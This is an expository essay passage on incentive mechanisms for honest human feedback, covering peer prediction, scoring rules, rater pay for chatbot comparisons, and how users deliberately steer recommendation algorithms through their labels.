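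## The view that honesty can be paid for: peer prediction

The Bayesian truth serum asks each user for an opinion and a prediction of other people's opinions, but most forms of peer prediction ask only for the opinion. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed the original version for product reviews and similar ratings. The organiser uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will report, then pays the first rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

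### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule pays a forecaster based on her forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the probabilities she believes maximizes her expected payment, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected payment.

Some rules that look fair aren't proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain, and her employer pays her an amount equal to the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Saying 60 per cent earns her 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, but saying 100 per cent earns her 0.60, so she exaggerates. Under the logarithmic rule, her pay is the natural logarithm of that probability instead. Saying 60 per cent then earns her −0.67 on average, while saying 80 per cent earns her −0.78. If she says 100 per cent and it stays dry, her loss is infinite.

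The squared-error rule in Hao and Duan's traffic scheme is also strictly proper. Hao and Duan score each report against road sensors, while Miller and colleagues score each rater's report against another rater's.

### From a report to a forecast

In the bluntness example, the share of yes-people is equally likely to be 60 or 20 per cent. A yes-person therefore estimates a 50 per cent chance that a randomly chosen peer will say yes, while a no-person estimates a 33.3 per cent chance.

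The developer can do the same sums. If a user says yes, the developer enters a forecast of 50 per cent on her behalf, and if she says no, a forecast of 33.3 per cent. The logarithmic rule scores this forecast against the peer's report. If the peer is honest, the expected scores are:

| User's real reaction | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Too blunt | −0.693 | −0.752 |
| Not too blunt | −0.693 | −0.637 |

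For example, a user whose true answer is yes but who lies gets a forecast of 33.3 per cent when she believes the probability is 50 per cent, so her expected score is 0.5 × ln(1/3) + 0.5 × ln(2/3) = −0.752. Both kinds of user do better by telling the truth, so honesty is an equilibrium. The scores are negative, but the developer can add 1.10 to each so that nobody owes money, and this doesn't change anyone's incentives.

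In an example from Miller and colleagues, a rater who had a bad experience with a product thinks the next rater has a 54 per cent chance of a good one, so a reward for matching the next rater's answer would lead her to hide her complaint. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she hides it. The site does this arithmetic for her, and she has to trust it to do so correctly.

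### What the developer has to know

With two possible replies, the payments set a cut-off. In the bluntness example, anyone who thinks her peer has more than a 41.5 per cent chance of saying yes earns more by saying yes herself, whatever she thought of the answer. The scheme works because this cut-off falls between the 33.3 per cent chance expected by people whose honest reply is no and the 50 per cent expected by those whose honest reply is yes.

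A developer with the wrong prior sets the wrong cut-off. Suppose a new version of the chatbot is blunter, and users know that the share is now either 90 or 50 per cent. Even a user who didn't mind the answer expects 57 per cent of her peers to say yes, so she says yes too. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings and modelling groups with different tastes separately. They also suggest letting raters report other information relevant to their peers' ratings, though this is less simple than asking one question.

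The payments also have to be large enough to make reading the answer worthwhile. A user who hasn't read it does best by saying no, which gives her an expected score of −0.683 points. Reading it and reporting honestly raises her expected score to −0.659, a gain of only 0.024. If reading costs her 10 cents' worth of effort, the developer has to pay at least $4.25 per point. With the constant that ensures no one owes money, this comes to about $1.87 per rating.

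### When everyone says "no"

Users can earn more than they would by being honest, without reading anything. If everyone always says no, the developer gives each peer a 66.7 per cent chance of saying no, the peer says no, and each user scores ln(2/3) = −0.405 points. At $4.25 per point, she gets $2.95 instead of the $1.87 she would get for honesty. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because a user who switches to yes alone scores only −0.693.

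Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, point out that such payments might therefore lead people to misreport when they would otherwise have told the truth. They also cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that the problem is unavoidable when two people answer a single yes-or-no question and report nothing else. For honesty to be an equilibrium, matching a peer's answer has to pay more than not matching it, whichever answer the peer gives. Honest people sometimes disagree, so they earn less than they would if they all gave whichever answer pays more for a match.

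With more respondents, the developer can usually make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) shows how to do this with a single yes-or-no question, by comparing each person with everyone else, choosing the scoring rule carefully and slightly modifying the payments. But the developer still has to know the prior, and people's reactions have to be positively correlated.

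### Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make constant answers worthless without knowing the prior. It requires each person to judge several items. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate reply 1, Ana also rates reply 2, and Ben also rates reply 3. Neither knows which reply they share. Ana's score is:

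(1 if they agree on reply 1) − (1 if her answer on reply 2 matches his on reply 3)

The second part measures how often Ana and Ben would agree merely because of how they usually answer. If both always say no, they agree on reply 1, but Ana's answer on reply 2 also matches Ben's on reply 3, so each earns 0.

Suppose each reply strikes either 60 or 20 per cent of users as too blunt, with equal probability and independently of other replies. Two honest users then agree 60 per cent of the time when they rate the same reply and 52 per cent of the time when they rate different ones, so honesty earns 0.08 on average. A user who finds a reply too blunt gains by saying so because her peer has a 50 per cent chance of calling that reply too blunt but only a 40 per cent chance of saying the same of another.

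The proof assumes that the replies are independent and alike before users react to them, and that users' reactions to the same reply are positively correlated. Users then earn more when everyone answers honestly than under any other combination of strategies, except that they earn the same if everyone swaps yes and no. Always saying no is still an equilibrium, because every answer earns 0 if the peer always says no, but users no longer have any reason to prefer it.

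### More than two answers

Extending this rule to longer scales can make it profitable to hide strong opinions. Suppose users can call a reply fine, curt or insulting. The table below gives the chance that Ana gives the answer in the row and Ben the answer in the column to the same reply, minus the chance that they do so for two unrelated replies. (The numbers are invented, and both users are honest.)

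| | Fine | Curt | Insulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | +0.15 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Curt | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Insulting | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.06 |

If the developer rewards only exact matches, honest users earn the sum of the diagonal, or 0.26. If everyone who feels insulted says "curt" instead, they also match users who found the reply curt, and each user earns 0.30. Shnayder and colleagues prove that exact matching rewards honesty most when a user's having one reaction makes every other reaction less likely in a peer. That condition fails here because someone who feels insulted thinks her peer is more likely than usual to have found the reply curt. Peer grades on a large online course platform did not meet it either.

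Their correlated agreement rule counts any pair of answers with a plus sign in the table as a match. Honest users now earn 0.30, and saying "curt" for "insulting" no longer earns them more. The developer needs to know only the signs. They can also be estimated from reports on many tasks, but then the guarantee is approximate.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty under this rule, and that answering without forming an opinion pays strictly less. They call this property informed truthfulness. It allows ties. In the example, "curt" and "insulting" have the same pattern of signs, so a user who felt insulted loses nothing by saying "curt". *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly better, which is that no two answers share a pattern.

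### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use a more general idea from their earlier work, which is to pay people for the mutual information between their reports. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about the other. One version adds up, over all pairs of answers x and y:

|P(x and y) − P(x) · P(y)|

P(x and y) is the chance that two users give the answers x and y to the same reply. The product is what that chance would be if their answers were unrelated. In the yes-or-no example, the total is 0.16, twice the 0.08 that honest users earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In the example with three answers, it is 0.60, twice what they earn under correlated agreement.

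As with the Bayesian truth serum, a user can't increase this measure of information by garbling her reaction, for instance by tossing a coin or merging two answers, so honesty earns her at least as much as any other strategy. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the mutual-information approach allows any pattern of correlation between answers. But according to Shnayder and colleagues, Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee that honesty earns the most holds only in the limit of many tasks.

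### Why swapped labels can pay as much as honest ones

If everyone swaps yes and no, their reports contain as much information as before, because anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. Payments for information therefore stay the same.

The problem affects any rule that doesn't use the prior. In a second group of users, the share who find a reply too blunt could be equally likely to be 40 or 80 per cent. If the first group, with its 60 or 20 per cent, swaps its labels, its reports look exactly like honest reports from the second group, and vice versa. A developer who can't tell which group is answering has to pay both the same for the same reports. So if honesty pays more than swapping in one group, it must pay less in the other.

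*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* proves a general version of this result. It also proposes a "Disagreement Mechanism", in which people give predictions as well as answers. The mechanism pays each person for agreeing with others but lowers everyone's pay when the group as a whole agrees too much. If everyone uses the same strategy, only a swap can pay as much as honesty in equilibrium.

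Swapping seems a minor problem in practice. Users would all have to adopt the same reversed meanings, and a developer could detect the swap by including a clearly rude reply.

### The peer truth serum

Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, ask about one item at a time and publish a running total of the answers. Such totals can ruin the Bayesian truth serum, but here the payment depends on them. A user earns something only if she matches her peer, and she earns more for an answer that has been rare so far:

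payment = 1 / (published share of her answer)

If 40 per cent of earlier users said yes, a match on yes pays 2.5 and a match on no pays 1.67. In the bluntness example, a yes-person expects 1.25 for saying yes and 0.83 for saying no. A no-person expects 1.11 for saying no and 0.83 for saying yes.

Faltings and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under two conditions, and that their payment rule is essentially the only one with this guarantee. Users must share a prior that is close to the published totals, and each user's reaction must raise the probability she gives to her own answer by a larger proportion than it raises any other answer's. A dissatisfied customer can meet the second condition and still think that most customers are satisfied. The original method requires all dissatisfied customers to revise their beliefs by the same amount, but this one doesn't.

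Constant answers can still pay well for a while. If everyone starts saying yes when the published share is 40 per cent, each user earns 2.5 at first. As that share approaches 100 per cent, the payment falls towards 1, below the 1.17 that honest users earn on average. But each user takes part only once, so the early ones keep what they gained.

### When raters agree about the wrong thing

All these rules reward people for agreeing more than chance would predict, and people may agree most about something the developer didn't ask about. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example in which evaluators grade essays. An evaluator who reads for quality judges it correctly 70 per cent of the time, but one who checks only writing style and grammar is right about those 90 per cent of the time. Half the essays are good, half are well written, and 80 per cent are either both or neither.

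With these numbers, evaluators who report quality honestly earn 0.08 each under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. If they all judge the writing instead, they each earn 0.32, and if they all judge length, which everyone can see without error, they each earn 0.50. A lone evaluator who judges the writing while everyone else judges quality earns about 0.10, more than the 0.08 she would earn by judging quality. So once evaluators can choose what to judge, reporting quality honestly is not an equilibrium.

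Raters of chatbot answers could do the same with length or formatting. To prevent this, Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking careful evaluators what a hasty evaluator would say, and paying more for information that takes more effort to obtain. They assume that people who know more can predict the opinions of people who know less. That seems plausible for grammar and quality, but when raters compare chatbot answers, it may be hard to say which of two reactions is more expert.

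### Paying for comparisons of chatbot answers

The multi-task rules don't fit the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, because those comparisons aren't independent. If a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C, she probably prefers A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this dependence to set raters' pay.

Suppose Ana compares A with B. The developer finds a third answer, C, that one peer has compared with B and another with A. If Ana says that A is better, her payment is:

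- 2 if the peers' picks put A above C and C above B
- −2 if they put B above C and C above A
- 0 otherwise

If she says that B is better, the 2 and the −2 are swapped. The rule works because a rater who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is unusually good and B unusually bad. She therefore expects C to do better against B than against A.

For instance, suppose the three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, but nobody knows which answer has which score. If her peers are honest, Ana's expected payment is 0.33 for an honest pick, −0.33 for a false one and 0 for a random one. It is also 0 if everyone always picks the first answer shown, or ignores the answers and tosses a coin.

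Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium for a broad class of comparison models, including Bradley-Terry. Honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses every pick, which pays the same. A rater needs to compare only one pair. The developer may have to collect extra comparisons to complete the triangles, but never more than six times the original number.

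Chen and colleagues tested the payments on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. With the original rankings, more than 75 per cent of people would have received a positive payment on average, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. This supports the assumption that comparisons by different people fit together. But they deliberately chose a fairly uniform group: women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent at least five minutes on their rankings. Nobody in the original survey was answering for these payments, so the test can't show how people would respond to them.

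The rule also extends to yes-or-no questions in a social network, where a person earns more for agreeing with a friend than with a stranger. On data from 1,892 users of the music service Last.fm, honest answers about whether they listened to Lady Gaga earned 0.37 on average, and random answers earned almost nothing.

Chen and colleagues assume that raters' preferences are similar enough for any rater to serve as a peer for any other. They think this is reasonable for the quality of chatbot answers but may fail for political opinions. If a rater's two peers hold the opposite political views, she expects them to rank the answers in reverse, so she earns more by reversing her own pick. So the rule may fail where developers have the most reason to worry about strategic misreporting. The rule also depends on raters caring only about their payment, not about what the model learns.

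### Later work on raters' effort

Chen and colleagues do not account for the effort raters spend reading the answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that unmonitored raters will label at random to save effort, even if they don't want to mislead anyone. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), therefore model a rater as choosing both how hard to work and whether to tell the truth. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have, covering uninformed equilibria, honesty and effort. They also propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say only that they "hope to prove" it has all three.

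A developer can also pay for effort without comparing annotators with each other. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) mixes in pairs of answers for which a reward model is more than 99.99 per cent sure which one people prefer, and pays a bonus to annotators who get all of these pairs right. In a test with 90 annotators, these pairs seemed to identify careful annotators better than questions that tell annotators which answer to give. Annotators don't know which pairs count, so the bonus gives them a reason to read every pair, but no reason to be honest about a pair on which people obviously disagree.

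Other researchers have tried to weaken the assumptions behind peer payments. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, calls the shared prior the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants and experts can make up for disagreement about the prior. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) deals with raters who want something other than the highest average score, such as a fixed bonus for passing a threshold. It looks for rules under which honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. Such rules require fairly simple scores.

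Even a perfect payment rule can only elicit a preference the rater has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion and make one up from cues in the question. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Random answers earn nothing under the multi-task rules, so a rater without an opinion has a reason to think harder. But if her peers respond to the same superficial cue, such as a longer answer, she can earn more by following it than by forming a view of her own.

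## The view that users are entitled to steer with their labels

Filters, aggregation rules and payments for honesty all treat a strategic label as a false report. Another view is that a label given to shape a feed is an instruction, not a report. A listener who skips a ballad because she wants more punk is telling the music service what to play, and if skipping is the only way she can do that, the service is at fault.

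### Descriptions and instructions

A service can read a label as a description of the user's reaction to an item, or as an instruction about what to show her next. The same action can be honest under one reading and false under the other:

| What she does | Read as a description | Read as an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a ballad she likes because she wants punk | False, because she likes the song | Honest, because she wants fewer ballads |
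| Gives a thumbs-up to a ballad she loves, although she has had enough of ballads | Honest, because she loves the song | False, because she doesn't want more |

Someone who sets a thermostat to 22 degrees is giving an instruction, not claiming that the room is already that warm. Companies also invite users to think of labels as instructions, for instance when Spotify explains that a thumbs-down brings fewer similar items.

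But a skip is a crude instruction that can't include a time limit or an exception. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that even controls such as "less of this" act only indirectly on a model that users can't inspect. They expect language models to let people state what they want directly, such as "nothing emotionally intense this week."

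A strategic label can still be dishonest when it is read as an instruction. Suppose the listener would like one ballad in every five songs, but skips all of them because she expects the service to respond too weakly. Read as an instruction, her skips mean "no ballads", which isn't what she wants. A defender of this view would still blame the service, since she exaggerates only to make up for its weak response.

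### How users say they shape their feeds

Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 people who used platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, also called RedNote. Most were aged 18 to 25. Researchers usually divide feedback into explicit feedback, such as ratings, and implicit feedback, such as clicks and viewing time. The interviews led Li and colleagues to use three categories:

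- Explicit feedback is direct input about a preference, such as marking a post "Not interested".
- Intentional implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour, such as clicking or swiping, that a user performs in order to influence recommendations.
- Unintentional implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour without that aim.

To change their feeds, 21 participants had used "Not interested", 20 had deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, and 19 had started a new search. Twelve had stopped using an app or switched to another, in some cases to let the recommendations "cool down". One talked loudly about certain topics, hoping the app was listening.

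The researchers then matched behaviours to purposes, counting each pairing once per participant. Customising the feed was the purpose in 31 of the 35 pairings that involved explicit feedback and 44 of the 58 that involved intentional implicit feedback. The second figure is less informative than it looks, because intentional implicit feedback is defined by the wish to influence recommendations.

People mostly used explicit feedback to remove inappropriate content (10 of 12 pairings) and intentional implicit feedback, especially new searches, to get more variety (24 of 29). This fits the view that people steer indirectly when they lack a suitable control. Li and colleagues suggest giving users a slider to set the balance between relevance and variety.

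Other findings fit less well. Some participants preferred swiping to pressing "Not interested" because it was quicker. One avoided the button because she thought that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it.

Deliberate signals also went wrong. A participant who searched for exam centres got posts about good-luck rituals, and another who had moved on to a new anime series kept getting posts about the old one.

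The sample was small and probably favoured engaged, educated users. Much of the behaviour they described also matched their actual reactions, since they often swiped past posts that bored them. The interviews therefore show that people steer, but not how often their labels contradict their reactions.

### Promoting a book for other readers

Users also steer algorithms for other people's benefit. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 American users, 32 of whom had engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video to help it spread. Users also organise campaigns, such as one by TikTok users to promote books by marginalised authors.

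The paper models when such a campaign works. The learner, a recommender system, starts with a table of how strongly each user engages with each item. It uses singular value decomposition to break the table into patterns, each with a weight. It keeps only the patterns with weights above a cut-off α, rebuilds the table from them and recommends each user's highest-scoring item. If several items tie, it picks the most popular. The cut-off represents limits on how much a platform can learn about people's tastes. A user's utility is her true interest in the item she receives.

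Suppose a book app has four bestsellers with 100 fans each and a niche book with 4 fans. Each reader has an interest of 1 in her favourite and 0 in every other book. Each pattern's weight is the square root of its number of fans, so each bestseller has a weight of 10 and the niche book a weight of 2. If α is 4, the app discards the niche pattern. The niche book's fans now seem to have no interests, so the app gives them a bestseller, which is worth 0 to them.

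Now ten fans of each bestseller overstate their interest in the niche book and rate it 0.9. The weight of the book's pattern rises to about 5.6, so the app keeps the pattern and recommends the book to its four fans. The 40 people who overstated their interest still get their own favourites, which they rate 1. Total utility rises from 400 to 404, and nobody is worse off.

In general, Fedorova and colleagues prove that the campaign works if the participants rate the niche item lower than any mainstream user rates her own favourite, and if:

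α² < min(σ², η²c + s) − η · √n · A

Here c is the number of participants, each of whom gives the niche item a rating of η, s is the sum of its fans' squared ratings, and n is the number of popular items. A is the highest total rating that the participants give to any one popular item, and σ is the smallest weight among the mainstream patterns. In the example, the left side is 16 and the right side is 36.4 − 18 = 18.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it requires nine participants from each group of fans when four from each would be enough in this example.

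Participants don't get better recommendations themselves, so they have a reason to take part only if they care at least slightly about the niche fans. The platform benefits even if the campaign is meant as a protest against it, because its recommendations become more accurate. If it profits from engagement, it also gains from the additional ratings.

### Why nobody loses in the model

The result that no user ends up worse off depends on several assumptions. In the main version, mainstream users have no interest in niche items, and the promoted book's fans like nothing else. An extension allows tastes to overlap, but it doesn't include a method for finding ratings that work.

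A campaign can't hurt fans of other niche books because they already receive items that are worth nothing to them. On a real platform, they may receive something they half enjoy, and a campaign could then make their feeds worse.

The model also omits any loss from taking part. If each of the 40 participants lost more than 0.1 by engaging with the niche book, together they would lose more than the four fans gain. The model leaves out authors too, although the bestselling authors lose four recommendations.

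Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend two of four new young-adult books to each reader. In the campaign, 80 per cent of the readers of popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelves and engaged with earlier work by the niche authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended each niche book to between 7 and 58 per cent of the test readers who had actually shelved it. In the mildest version of the campaign, that rose to between 90 and 100 per cent, and overall accuracy hardly fell.

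This suggests that a campaign can work without the model's strict assumptions. But each book had only 10 to 26 interested test readers, and few real campaigns could recruit 80 per cent of mainstream readers.

### Written requests and editable profiles

If users give false labels because they lack a better way to steer their recommendations, platforms can give them one. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in the United States in December 2025 and extended it to the rest of the app by June 2026. The feature shows users a summary of the topics behind their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of (Instagram, *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025).

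Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes how users of Threads, the company's text-based social network, can adjust their feeds by writing "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want to see more or less of. The request changes their feed for three days, and other users can repost it to apply it to their own feeds.

Spotify announced its editable Taste Profile in March 2026. According to Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization*, the first test would be in New Zealand, and users' edits would influence what appears on their homepage.

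A control removes the motive for a false click only if it overrides most of the click's effect. In the cat video example, a click gains the user 1 now but loses her 4.4 later. If she could ask for a mixed feed and the platform ignored the click, she would watch the video. If her request only halved the click's effect, she would still lose 2.2 later, so she would avoid the video. For her to watch it, the request has to cancel more than three quarters of the effect.

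Clicks still affect what these platforms show. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that Instagram bases its initial list of topics on a user's recent activity. In Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*, Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, says that if users engage with many of the posts they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them. A user who wants basketball posts only during the playoffs therefore has a reason to hold back her likes, while someone who wants a lasting change has a reason to like posts she doesn't much enjoy.

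The controls also have limits. Engadget points out that Instagram users can't ask for fewer ads. Someone who wants more posts about an illness may prefer to steer with clicks rather than ask publicly on Threads. Users can also exaggerate in writing, for instance by asking for "only punk" if "more punk" has had too little effect. Some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had never noticed that they could edit their chosen topics.

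These features probably reduce the motive to distort clicks, especially for users who want a simple change of topic. But the announcements from Instagram and Meta include no figures on whether people clicked more honestly. Platforms must also decide what to do when a user's written request conflicts with her behaviour, or with the ideals in a written profile. Liu and colleagues see this as partly a moral question about which version of the user the system should serve.

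### What steering does to other people

The main reply to this view is that a user's labels also affect what other people receive. A service can use a label as evidence for everyone if it is a description, but a label meant as an instruction should change only that user's feed. The service cannot tell from the data which of these a skip was.

Suppose a service plays a new song to 1,000 listeners and 600 of them like it. The 400 who dislike it skip it, and 200 of those who like it also skip it, intending only to keep their own playlists varied. The service records 600 skips and estimates that only 40 per cent of listeners like the song. If it recommends only songs that most listeners like, it stops playing this one to new listeners, although 60 per cent of them would enjoy it.

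The service can't solve this by treating every skip as an instruction, because it would then ignore the 400 listeners who actually disliked the song. It can also mistake ordinary use for an instruction. Several people in the study by Li and colleagues had searched for something they needed only once, then found their feeds full of it.

Li and colleagues suggest that when someone repeatedly swipes past a topic, a platform could ask whether she wants to see less of it. If she says yes, it could change her feed without counting her swipes against the posts in other people's feeds. Frequent questions would be annoying, though, and users who want to influence other people's feeds might not answer them honestly.

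A right to steer other people's feeds is harder to defend than a right to steer one's own. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 20 people had avoided engaging with content to keep it out of other people's feeds. Eight wanted to filter out material they considered harmful, and seven mentioned politics. The people whose feeds they filtered might have disagreed with them, and groups with hostile aims can use the same methods.

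When a system pools its users' labels, each label affects other people as well as the person who gives it. Users may still be entitled to a say in how a chatbot behaves, but their ratings are then votes, and the developer has to guard against tactical voting.

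## Three views on aspirational labels and actual behaviour

When a user asks for more documentaries and then clicks on comedies, a platform has to decide which label to follow. People often rate films by one standard and choose them by another. One view is that behaviour is the truer label. A second is that the stated ideal is. A third is that a system cannot infer what the user wants directly from either, and has to model the conflict between them.

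### Netflix's change from stars to thumbs

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to Variety, its vice president of product, Todd Yellin, had told journalists a few weeks earlier that users gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes him as saying, "What you do versus what you say you like are different things."

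Netflix's official explanation, in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, was different: many members were confused about what the stars did. It doesn't mention documentaries. On shopping sites a star rating counts towards a public average, but on Netflix it only adjusted the member's own suggestions. Liedtke (2017) reports in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* that many subscribers also thought the stars beside a film they hadn't rated were an average, when they were a personal prediction. In tests, thumbs brought in three times as many ratings as stars.

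Netflix had also begun to rely on viewing data well before 2017. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, explain that when the company mainly posted DVDs, a star rating was its main evidence that a member had watched a film. With streaming, Netflix could record what each member played, when, on which device, and which suggestions they passed over. So the thumbs were mostly a way to collect more and clearer ratings, and Netflix kept using the old star ratings.

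The confusion about what the stars mean makes the documentary ratings hard to interpret. A member who thinks she is reviewing a film for other people may give an excellent documentary five stars even if she rarely wants to watch one. She may also give five stars to a film she loved but never watches again. Neither rating is false, so the gap between ratings and viewing doesn't show that members misreported their reactions.

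Netflix thinks members rated more once they understood that the system used their thumbs ratings to learn their tastes. But the same knowledge gives them a reason to choose ratings that steer their recommendations, even when those ratings don't reflect what they liked.

### The case for behaviour

Giving a documentary five stars takes a second and may flatter the person doing it, while watching it takes an evening. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo, Netflix's recommendation team called many ratings "aspirational" and pointed out that members may not want a highly rated film after a long day at work. This seems a strong argument for relying on behaviour rather than ratings. A tired viewer who skips a film she rated highly may know more about what suits her that evening than she did when she rated it, so she isn't necessarily failing to live up to her ratings.

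Viewing data predicts what people will watch better than star ratings do, but it would do so even if people regretted watching. Cancellations are better evidence of what people value, since they can decide to cancel when no film is tempting them. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that years of work on personalisation and recommendations cut the share of subscribers who leave each month by several percentage points. This suggests that members valued the results, although some people keep paying for a service out of habit.

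### The case for the stated ideal

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly all the potato chips, and the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. She may love chips, or she may be hoping that he will move the bowl out of reach. If he treats her eating as proof of what she wants, he may make matters worse, although he could safely refill a bowl of salad.

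The guest's ideal has an advantage because she can form it away from the chips and consider how she will feel tomorrow, which she doesn't do when she reaches for another handful. Kleinberg and colleagues also observe that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users. They give no figures, but if this is true, time spent on a platform can't be a simple measure of how much people benefit from it.

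But people can state an ideal without giving anything up, and a person who plans on Sunday to watch documentaries all week isn't tired yet. She may also find it hard to say what she needs, which *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason not to rely on asking people. Experiments can test whether people are better off when a system follows their ideals, which neither label can show by itself.

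### Two selves and one viewing record

Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. They split each user into two selves. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the video in front of the user. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count in the model as her actual ones. If a video hooks system 1, she automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, knowing that she may get stuck there.

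For a user who opens the app, the model gives:

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here p, which the paper calls "moreishness", is the chance that a video hooks system 1, and q is the chance after each video that system 2 still wants more. While system 2 is interested, a video is worth v on average. W is what she could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere. The first term in each formula covers the videos she wants. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough, when she gains nothing from each video and forgoes W.

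Suppose v is 2.5 and W is 1, and compare two feeds:

| | q | p | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Feed B | 0.8 | 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The platform sees average sessions of ten videos in both cases. If it increases feed B's moreishness, sessions get longer and the user benefits less. When p reaches about 0.88, the average session is 12.5 videos and her benefit is zero. Any further increase makes her stop visiting, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

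In the model, behaviour is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. A platform that maximises session length then comes close to maximising the user's benefit. But session length can be misleading even when system 1 plays no part. For example, a viewer may spend longer on a series of instructional videos than on a short video that answers her question, yet get less value from the series.

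The platform could find out which feed it has by asking users how long they wanted to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In feed B, users want five videos on average and watch ten, and the gap of five implies that p is 5/6. But the survey answers are also labels that users supply themselves. If the platform used them to adjust each user's feed, someone who wanted a much calmer feed could claim she had wanted only two videos, and the platform would estimate p at 8/9. She has less reason to misreport if the platform uses the survey only to check overall whether longer sessions leave people more satisfied.

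### What it costs to teach the algorithm

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what a user has to do to align an algorithm designed to maximise engagement with her real interests. In this model, her system 2 decides whether to accept each suggestion, and her system 1 decides how long she then stays. The algorithm learns what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

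One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose a calm suggestion is worth 10 to her and keeps her listening for 10 songs, while a suggestion of the singer is worth 8 and keeps her listening for 20. If she accepts both, the algorithm will suggest the singer. She can teach it to suggest calm music by refusing the singer, but she gives up the 8 each time. Her refusal is a strategic misreport, because she would have enjoyed the songs.

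If only people who prefer calm music ever refuse the singer, one refusal identifies her as one of them. She gives up 8 now and gains 2 on every later suggestion. If each suggestion counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, refusing is worth 90 in total and giving in is worth 80. If each counts only 70 per cent as much, refusing is worth about 23 and giving in about 27, so she gives in.

Shirali expresses this as a minimum horizon, which is roughly the number of suggestions she has to take into account:

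horizon > value of calm music / (value of calm music − value of the singer)

In the example, the minimum is 10/2, or 5. A listener who discounts by 10 per cent at each step has a horizon of 10, and one who discounts by 30 per cent has a horizon of 3.3. If the singer were worth 9 instead of 8, the minimum would rise to 10, because the listener would give up more now to gain less later.

This threshold applies when most of the algorithm's other users really want the singer. If enough listeners prefer calm music and would refuse the singer, the algorithm predicts this and suggests calm music from the start. The listener then gets what she wants without refusing anything.

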